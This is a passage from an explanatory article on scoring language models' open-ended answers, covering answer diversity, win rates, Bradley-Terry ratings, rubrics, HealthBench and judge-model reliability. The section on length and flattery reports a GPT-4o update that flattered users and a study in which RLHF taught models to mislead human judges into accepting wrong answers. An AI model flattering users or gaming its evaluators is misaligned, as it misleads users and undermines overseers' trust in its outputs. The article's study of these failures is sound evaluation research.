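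This compares eight people with one model, and one person asked eight times would probably name the same car each time. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and add that a car buyer may want a consistent recommendation. But a user who asks for a roll of a 20-sided die doesn't want the same number every time. A low count of different answers is therefore a fault only for some of the prompts, and the study doesn't measure how often users want variety.

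Three leading models gave answers about as varied as people's when the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one. Telling models to give unique answers without showing them the earlier ones had little effect.

### Do different models give the same answers?

If one model repeats itself, a user can try another. Jiang and colleagues tested whether that helps. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from every model, with 25 models in the main analysis. They turned each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors' directions were, where a similarity of 1 means the directions are identical.

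When a single model answered the same query repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

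These similarities are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated queries have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be closer than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

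In the original study, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times as many, so the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the metaphors didn't fall into two groups. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Among 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% used a river. The answers still vary little, since most share one idea and the rest are spread over many rare ones. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

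Neither study shows that people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model that does so may accurately reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Variety and fit as separate scores

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measure the spread of ideas with semantic entropy. They draw ten possible next steps in a solution, group those that mean the same, and add up the probability P(c) of each group c. The entropy is then

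H = −Σ P(c) × log P(c).

H is 0 for the model that always answers "Silver Mist" and log 5, or about 1.61, for the model that draws evenly from five names.

Semantic entropy, which other researchers had introduced to detect hallucinations, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over answers with different meanings. When a question has one right answer, a wide spread means that the model is uncertain and must often be wrong, but on an open-ended request it may mean that the model can give several good answers. Because high entropy can reflect either useful variety or confusion, Tan and colleagues use language models as judges to score separately how well the finished answer fulfills the request.

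Three people judged which of two models had the broader range of ideas on 50 problems that involve using household objects in unusual ways. Semantic entropy agreed with the majority's verdict with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.49 for embedding similarity and at most 0.37 for measures that count repeated words. Semantic entropy therefore matched human judgment somewhat better than the similarity score in *Artificial Hivemind*, at least on these problems.

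Semantic entropy did not rise steadily as models became larger or newer. The method measures the alternatives at each step, then always continues with the most probable one. A user would receive only the resulting solution, so a high score doesn't guarantee that repeated requests would produce different answers.

### One answer, different users

Variety matters partly because people have different tastes. The expected score in the first section gave each answer one mark, s(a), whoever had asked the question. If tastes differ, the mark depends on the user u as well as the query and the answer:

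expected score for user u = Σ P(a | q) × s(q, a, u).

Suppose 60% of people who ask for a wedding toast want a funny one and 40% want a sentimental one. Each person gives 1 to the kind they want and 0 to the other.

| Model | Score among the 60% | Score among the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always funny | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Funny 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Funny half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
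| Asks which kind the user wants | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Among the models that don't ask, the one that is always funny has the highest average, although it never gives 40% of its users the kind of answer they want. If a model is funny with probability x, its average is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is highest at x = 1. Training such a model to raise its average would therefore push it towards ignoring the minority completely.

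An answer key would hide the minority's preference even more. If the evaluator took a vote and marked the funny toast as correct, the model that is always funny would score 1.

As with programs, retrying helps only if the answers vary. The model that writes a funny toast 60% of the time and a sentimental one otherwise has a 92% chance of producing at least one sentimental toast in five attempts, while the model that is always funny has no chance.

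The example is extreme because everyone gives the wrong kind of toast a zero. If the sentimental minority gave a funny toast 0.7, the model that is always funny would average 0.88 and nobody would be badly served. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to report each group's score or collect enough ratings to see their distribution.

### Noise or taste?

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. Many datasets for training models have only about three ratings per item, which is too few to show whether a minority of people disagree.

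They measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is 0 if everyone agrees and highest if the votes are spread evenly over the options. Most of the comparisons had entropy towards the high end. On some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

The researchers attribute this to individual preferences, which is plausible for mottos and metaphors. But if two answers are about equally good, people may choose almost at random. Suppose 25 people vote and the split is 15 to 10. Perhaps 15 of them reliably prefer the first answer and 10 reliably prefer the second, or perhaps all 25 are nearly indifferent and each has a 60% chance of choosing the first. We can't tell which is true from one vote per person.

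The spread of the votes in *Artificial Hivemind* could come from settled differences in taste or from indifference. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two. People with settled tastes would repeat their choice every time, while indifferent people who pick one answer 60% of the time and the other 40% would repeat theirs only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A researcher could also test whether the people who prefer the sentimental toast at one wedding prefer it at the next.

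If people disagree because their ratings are noisy, an evaluator can estimate quality better by averaging over more people. If they disagree because their tastes differ, the average may not match anyone's preferences, and a model would serve people better by learning what each person wants.

Automatic quality scores also matched the average human rating less well on answers where people disagreed. This may be partly because votes spread evenly over a five-point scale always average close to 3, and any score correlates poorly with averages that hardly vary.

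### The parts that can still be checked

Most requests without a correct answer still contain something that an answer can get wrong. Someone with a bad knee who can train three days a week might ask for a plan to qualify for a marathon. Many plans would do, but a plan would be bad if it scheduled five sessions a week, included an exercise the person's doctor had ruled out, or gave the wrong qualifying time. An evaluator can check for each of these errors, and the probability that a plan passes every check is a correct-answer probability.

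If an answer that fails a check is worth nothing, then

expected score = P(passes the checks) × average score of the answers that pass.

Suppose two models both produce plans that pass the checks 80% of the time. If the passing plans average 0.9 for one model and 0.4 for the other, the overall scores are 0.72 and 0.32. The checks can't detect this difference, but they are still worth making because a plan that injures someone is worse than a dull one.

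The checks cover a lot of a translation or a piece of health advice, but very little of a horse's name, since all five names pass. The criteria Tan and colleagues gave their judges also varied in how much could be checked. For the household problems, the judges assessed whether a solution was feasible, safe and effective, and somebody could settle much of that by trying it. For stories, they assessed coherence, realism and whether the plot was complete, which takes a reader's judgement.

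Doing well on tightly specified writing also doesn't guarantee doing well with more freedom. On the writing test *HoWToBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 15% lower on guided tasks than on completion tasks, and 18.8% lower on open ones. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

Users can make more of an answer checkable by saying what they want. If someone asks for a funny wedding toast that runs under two minutes and doesn't mention the groom's first marriage, a grader can check for three things that would otherwise be matters of taste, but whether the jokes are good still depends on the guests.

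People often work out such conditions as they go. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Unless that prompt is very detailed, a grader has fewer stated wishes to check and the model has to guess the rest.

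## What scores are used for open-ended answers instead?

The expected score in the first section requires a mark for every possible answer. Requests such as a wedding toast or a training plan have no answer key, so the mark usually comes from a judge, either a person or another language model. The judge compares the answer with a rival one or checks it against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for that request.

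### One point for beating another answer

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The winner earns 1 and the loser 0. These are the same two marks as in the original definition, but an answer's mark now depends on its opponent. Model A's win rate against model B on a request q is

win rate = Σ P_A(a | q) × P_B(b | q) × P(judge prefers a to b),

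where the sum runs over all pairs of answers a and b.

Evaluators differ in how they score ties. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write by giving it 1 for beating a reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI work, gives 1 for a win or a tie. A model with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses would score 0.55 under the first rule and 0.70 under the second. If two equally good models tied 30% of the time, the second rule would give each of them 0.65, so a score above 0.5 under that rule doesn't by itself show that a model is better.

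Win rate has a simple relation to accuracy on questions that do have correct answers. Suppose the judge always prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one and otherwise tosses a coin. If model A is correct with probability p and model B with probability r, then

win rate of A = p(1 − r) + ½[pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)] = ½ + ½(p − r).

A model that is right 95% of the time would have a win rate of 0.55 against one that is right 85% of the time, and so would a model that is right 15% of the time against one that is right 5% of the time. The win rate measures the difference between the models but not how good either is. On open-ended requests, a model could likewise win most of its comparisons without writing anything useful.

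### Turning wins into ratings

To rank dozens of models without comparing every pair, evaluators often use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each contestant a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. A 100-point gap between two models' ratings means the higher-rated model wins 64% of the time, a 200-point gap means 76%, and a 400-point gap means 91%. Many leaderboards call these scores Elo ratings, after the similar system in chess.

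Only differences between ratings affect the formula, so the evaluator has to fix one rating arbitrarily. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and other professional work, fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, which implies that it would beat the DeepSeek model in about 82% of comparisons. Muse Wonder Full had 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856, but the margins of error were about 26 points, too wide to rank the three.

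Ratings can only be compared if they are on the same scale. On June 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1932 on an earlier version of the benchmark. Six days later it reset the scale, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. So Claude Fable 5.2's lower rating of 1830 in November doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

The choice of opponents can also change the order of the models. Suppose three models write wedding toasts, one funny, one short and one sentimental, and the judges fall into three equal groups:

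| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funny | Short | Sentimental |
| 2 | Short | Sentimental | Funny |
| 3 | Sentimental | Funny | Short |

Suppose one model writes funny toasts, another writes short ones, and a third writes sentimental ones. Funny toasts beat short ones two times in three, short ones beat sentimental ones just as often, and sentimental ones beat funny ones just as often. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle, so it rates all three models equally and predicts 50% for every pair. If the evaluator added ten more models that write short toasts, the funny model would be rated above the sentimental one because it does better against short toasts. Neither model would have changed, and the sentimental one would still win most of their direct comparisons.

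### Length, flattery and persuasive mistakes

A judge's preference also depends on things that don't help the user, and length is the best-documented of these. AlpacaEval, a 2023 test with 805 instructions, has a judge model compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be more concise or more verbose. Its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to be verbose.

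A regression corrects for length by predicting each verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero in the fitted regression gives the corrected win rates. The correction narrowed the range for the same baseline model to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

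The correction estimates how the judge would have voted if the answers had been equally long. That is fair if the extra length is padding, but if a longer answer is better because it covers something the shorter one omits, the correction may remove some of the credit it deserves.

Flattery caused a more public failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The automatic evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

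Judges may also approve of answers that are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small, now long outdated models with rewards that stood in for human approval, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. People accepted more answers from the models after this training, although the models had not become more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

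The formula for faulty tests in the section on code also describes this failure. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. If training raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 64%, approval rises to 0.72 even though the answers are no better. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because their questions had correct answers, but on an open-ended request nobody would have an answer key to compare the approval rate with.

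### Professionals comparing finished work

An obvious remedy is to use better judges. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, people who do the job in question judge the answers. One task for an audio technician is to draw a one-page plan of a band's stage, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. Many different drawings would be acceptable, but one that left out the drummer's microphone would be wrong.

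In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers left these signs in because removing them would have changed the work.

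Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. When GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models usually appear on GDPval-AA instead, which rates them against each other, so the ratings don't show how they compare with professionals.

Experts considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mainly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by 5 points. A client might well value that improvement, but grading the facts in the documents against an answer key would miss most of it.

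Work that loses can still be useful. The researchers asked other experts to re-examine tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, they thought the model's work was better after all. The rest, nearly half, was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. When a usable report and a dangerous one both lose, both count as zero in the win rate, much as "about 80 °C" and "100 °C" both get zero under strict scoring.

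*Joules-to-GDP* scores answers in dollars, crediting a model with the full value of a task for a win or tie and, again, nothing for a loss. This probably undervalues work that is usable but second best.

Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what a win rate might mean for someone's working day. Suppose an expert has the model try once, reviews the result and does the task alone if the model's work is worse than their own would be. If w is the model's win rate, the expected time is

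model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task alone.

On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won outright 39.0% of the time. If the expert reviews its output and redoes the task whenever it doesn't win, the average time is roughly 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The expert would work 1.12 times as fast as without the model, although GPT-5 itself was 90 times as fast as the expert. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and using it would have slowed the expert down. With these times, a model has to win more than about 28% of comparisons to save time.

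This calculation undervalues usable work that lost, because it assumes the expert throws all of it away. It also understates the harm from mistakes, because it leaves out the damage from catastrophic ones and assumes the expert catches every bad result.

GDPval tasks also spell out what the client wants. GPT-5's work got worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving the model to find the relevant data and work out the format. A win rate on the full instructions would therefore overstate how well the model serves someone who gives less detail.

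OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) provides a little evidence on whether the scores track what people choose to use. It compares departments of businesses that use ChatGPT. Departments tended to increase their use of advanced models faster if GPT-5.6 had improved more on their kind of work in GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship.

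### Points for each criterion

A rubric replaces the single mark of 1 or 0 with several, one for each criterion. If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = Σ w_k × g_k / (sum of the positive weights).

Negative weights are penalties for things an answer should not contain. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and the rubric is:

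| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help urgently | 5 | Yes |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 3 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | No |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | Yes |

The answer scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4. Another answer that only told the parent in technical language to get medical help would score 0.5. If the penalty for aspirin were 2 instead of 4, the first answer would score higher, at 0.6. The weights therefore reflect a medical judgement about how much good advice makes up for a dangerous suggestion.

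Averaging over the model's possible answers gives

expected score = Σ w_k × P(the model meets criterion k) / (sum of the positive weights).

Each term contains the probability that the answer meets one criterion, rather than the probability that the whole answer is correct. A model that meets the three positive criteria with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and recommends aspirin with probability 0.2 has an expected score of (4.5 + 2.1 + 1.2 − 0.8)/10 = 0.70. If the rubric's only criterion is "the answer is correct", the expected score is the same as in the original definition.

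The wording of a criterion can change the score. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, point out that any penalty can be rewritten as a positive criterion, such as 4 points for not recommending aspirin. The two answers above would then score 8/14 and 9/14 instead of 4/10 and 5/10. Their order stays the same, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so this request would have less effect on the difference between two models' benchmark averages. Rewording criteria on only some requests could therefore reverse the order of the models.

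Some evaluators don't let an answer's good points make up for its bad ones. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks and gives credit only if an answer meets all the criteria for its task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 33.2%, for GPT-6 Astra. A model can score this low while meeting most of the criteria. If it met each of 13 criteria, about the average per task, with probability 0.92, independently, it would meet all of them only 34% of the time.

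All-or-nothing grading again measures the probability of a correct answer, but counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. This suits legal or financial work where one error can spoil the whole document. For the parent's question, an answer that recommended aspirin and one that was slightly too technical would both score zero.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test that uses rubrics. The model being tested writes the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, nearly ten on average and 48,562 in total (LLM Stats, *HealthBench*). A judge model checks whether the reply meets each one.

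Current scores are just under 60%, though the scoring versions differ. As of May 2026, Kimi K2-Thinking-0905 scored highest of the five models on LLM Stats, at 58.0%. In June, OpenAI reported length-adjusted scores of 55.8 to 57.0 for its GPT-5.6 models, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench*. The adjustment raised the top GPT-5.6 model's score from 55.6 to 57.0, presumably because its replies were fairly short, averaging 1,764 characters. On a separate set of clinical tasks, LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the top scorer, at 60.5.

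A score of 58% is the average share of points earned, not the share of replies that are good. Every reply could earn a little over half of its points, or some could earn nearly all and others almost none. The average also doesn't show how much one model's replies to the same conversation vary. The survey reports that worst-case scores were about a third lower than average ones and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. These findings are from 2025, and newer models may be more consistent.

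### Judge models and the people they replace

Expert comparisons are slow and expensive, so judge models do most of the grading. Evaluators check these models by measuring how often they agree with people. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

The gap is probably larger than those two figures suggest, because the experts' inconsistency lowers both. Ignoring ties, suppose every comparison has a verdict that most experts would give, and each expert gives it with probability g. Two experts then agree with probability g² + (1 − g)², which is 0.71 when g is about 0.82. If the automated grader gives the usual verdict with probability h, it agrees with a single expert with probability hg + (1 − h)(1 − g), which is 0.66 when h is about 0.75. On these assumptions, the grader is about 8 percentage points less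 reliable than an expert, rather than 5.

Like bad tests, random mistakes by a judge make differences between models look smaller, because they pull every win rate towards 50%. If a judge is right three times in four, a model that should win 90% of its comparisons will win only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. The better model still comes out ahead, so a large enough test can rank the models correctly despite random mistakes. Systematic mistakes are more harmful because they can change the order of the models.

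Earlier research found that judge models favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. An evaluator can cancel most of the position effect by showing the judge each pair in both orders, or by putting each model's answer first equally often, as *Joules-to-GDP* does. The length effect is harder to remove because an answer's length depends partly on its content.

Rubrics are meant to help by giving the judge specific things to look for. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. They chose difficult pairs. In some, the answer that people rejected was better formatted, more confident in tone, or at least 1.5 times as long as the other. In others, judge models had reasoned badly.

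Each judge chose between answers first with no rubric, then with a rubric it wrote itself, and finally with one that people had written from the request alone. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
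| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored below the 50% that guessing would give, as one would expect on pairs chosen to mislead. These figures are too low to represent ordinary answers. Comparing the columns is more informative, because they use the same judge and pairs and differ only in the rubric.

The models' rubrics were long but often differed from the ones people wrote. Five methods of generating them recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked.

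Generating more criteria didn't help much. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% no matter how many automatic rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with two human criteria per request and 85.3% with up to eight.

The remaining errors came partly from judges misapplying good rubrics. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that the second answer failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

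Two people separately drafted each human-written rubric, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on and removed subjective ones. This makes the rubrics more reliable, but when people want different answers to a request, it also removes the criteria they disagree about.

### Can models learn to write better rubrics?

Shen and colleagues found that a poor rubric can be worse than none. On 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a rubric it wrote from the request alone. When it could look at sample answers before writing the rubric, its accuracy was 66.8%.

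Their own method starts with eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, that criterion doesn't distinguish the answers well, so a model splits it into narrower ones. "Gives sound advice" might become "names a symptom that needs urgent care". The method then drops criteria that repeat others, and criteria that favour answers from a weak model over those from a stronger one. It repeats these steps until the model stops producing useful new criteria.

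The last step sets the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count too heavily. Suppose there are m equally informative criteria with equal weights, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. In the bound that Shen and colleagues derive for the chance of a wrong verdict, these criteria are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten criteria are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. A long checklist may therefore contain little more information than a short one.

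With the full method, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3% on JudgeBench. But JudgeBench consists of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, so this result mostly concerns questions with one right answer. On a large set of preferences from Chatbot Arena users, which is closer to open-ended use, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 73.7%, a much smaller gain than on JudgeBench. The filter also relies on the stronger model's answers being better, so it could remove a valid criterion that the weaker model meets more often, such as brevity.

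### Different judges, the same mistakes

If judges made unrelated mistakes, an evaluator could get more accurate verdicts by taking a majority vote. Three judges that were each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would still be right only 80% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how much the models' mistakes overlap. They compared three fast language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which output only a probability for each permitted verdict. All five graded 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels. On yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench, their accuracy ranged from 70.4% to 79.6%.

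The researchers then selected the mistakes that Jev was most confident about on the criteria with graded levels, 12 from each of seven sets. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider's confident mistakes, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive language models repeated the mistakes nearly as often, and taking the middle verdict of several judges was never clearly better than using the best judge alone.

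On all seven sets, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, so treating agreement between judge models as a sign of accuracy would make an evaluator too confident. The effect was large for essays by language learners, where 36.3% of the human labels were in the top two levels, but Jev and the language models each placed at most 4.2% of their verdicts there.

Some of these "mistakes" may not be mistakes. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good an essay has to be for full marks. Rao and Callison-Burch can't separate these explanations, but in each case the judge models share a standard that differs from the raters', and adding another judge model wouldn't reveal the difference.

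### What each score takes for granted

Different scores can rank the same models differently. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model but met only 42% of the rubric, against 56% for Claude Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, a gap at which GPT-5.6 Sol would win 56% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra was ahead on GDP.pdf, which uses all-or-nothing rubrics. The tasks also differ, so the scoring method may not be the only reason the rankings change.

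An overall ranking has to combine such results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that averages nine benchmarks, including pairwise ratings, all-or-nothing rubrics, software tests and factual questions. Whoever builds such an index has to decide how many rating points count as much as one percentage point of correct answers, because the scores don't determine this.

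Unlike the original definition, win rate doesn't need an answer key or tests, but it assumes that a judge can recognise the more useful answer by reading it, without being swayed by length, flattery or a convincing mistake. It also assumes that the opponent is a sensible standard. Bradley-Terry ratings further assume that one number per model can predict its results against every opponent, which fails when judges tend to prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A.

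A rubric stays closer to the original definition because each criterion is a question with a right answer. But using one also means assuming that the criteria cover what the particular user cares about, and that the weights reflect how much each criterion matters to them. If a model does the judging, either kind of score also depends on the model applying the same standard as the people it replaces.

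## Does accuracy predict quality on open-ended tasks?

Judging open-ended answers requires experts, many voters, or a judge model, which has its own biases. An accuracy test is much cheaper. If accuracy also predicted the quality of a model's summaries and advice, the probability of a correct answer would be a useful measure of helpfulness even for requests that have no correct answer.

People use accuracy to predict two things. When choosing between models, they want to know whether users would prefer the more accurate one. When they have steered a model and its accuracy hasn't changed, they want to know whether its other answers are still as good. Accuracy could predict one of these well and the other poorly.

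### Comparing different models

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark scores directly with human opinion in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They tested four Llama 2 chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' conversations with GPT-3.5's, using more than 13,000 single questions and longer dialogues. The requests included how to cook minestrone and how to make a message to a neighbour friendlier.

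Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, and some MMLU subjects, such as nutrition and sociology, were among the best predictors. But models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings on safety and on prompts meant to draw out dishonest or harmful answers. For help with language, such as rewording a sentence, most benchmarks did not correlate with the ratings.

Four models are very few for estimating a correlation. If two sets of scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four models, so a correlation above 0.8 would occur by chance one time in ten. The four models also differ mainly in size, so any two abilities that improve with size will correlate across them, even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated.

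Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings with a regression fitted to the other three models, and most predictions were close to the actual ratings. But with about 150 benchmark scores as inputs and only three models to fit, the regression may have done little more than infer a model's size. The researchers warn against reading too much into this result.

*RSI Arena* (2026) compares benchmark scores with human votes for ten models. These are some of the correlations:

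| Benchmark | What it contains | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat requests, graded by a judge model | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat requests, graded by a judge model | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming problems | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlations of SciCode and GPQA with human ratings exceed this threshold, so accuracy on some tests does track those ratings. But the two best predictors already score open-ended answers, so their success is little evidence that accuracy predicts human ratings.

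The low figures for mathematics are less certain than they look. A 95% confidence interval around 0.10 runs from roughly −0.57 to 0.69, and the one around GPQA's 0.77 runs from 0.27 to 0.94. The intervals overlap, so GPQA may not be a better predictor than the AIME.

*RSI Arena* also suggests that voters' preference for long answers may explain some of the mismatch between the mathematics scores and the ratings. A model can do better on a benchmark by reasoning for longer, yet still give a short final answer. When two answers differed in length, the longer one won 72% of the decisive votes, and the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers. Correcting for style shrank the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated models from 365 points to 208, but hardly changed the correlation between the ratings and overall benchmark progress, which went from 0.73 to 0.72.

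The same benchmark can also predict ratings well in one study and badly in another. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared 13 models' benchmark scores with their Chatbot Arena ratings. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, had the highest correlation, at about 0.97. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the highest of many correlations is usually partly due to luck. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also had a strong correlation, but GPQA had a weak one. How well a benchmark predicts ratings evidently depends on which models and voters a study includes.

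### When the scores bunch together

Accuracy can only predict which of two models people will prefer if the models differ in accuracy. Among the leading models, on older tests, they hardly do. *LivingArena* (2026) lists scores on MMLU-Pro and Chatbot Arena ratings from June 10, 2026, including these:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2% | 1474 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8% | 1492 |
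| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 1498 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 91.5% | 1457 |

The first three models rank in opposite orders on MMLU-Pro and in user ratings, but the differences are small. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro, and the 24-point gap in their ratings means users would prefer Opus 4.6 about 53% of the time. The MMLU-Pro scores come from public sources, so differences in how people ran the test could account for a point or two.

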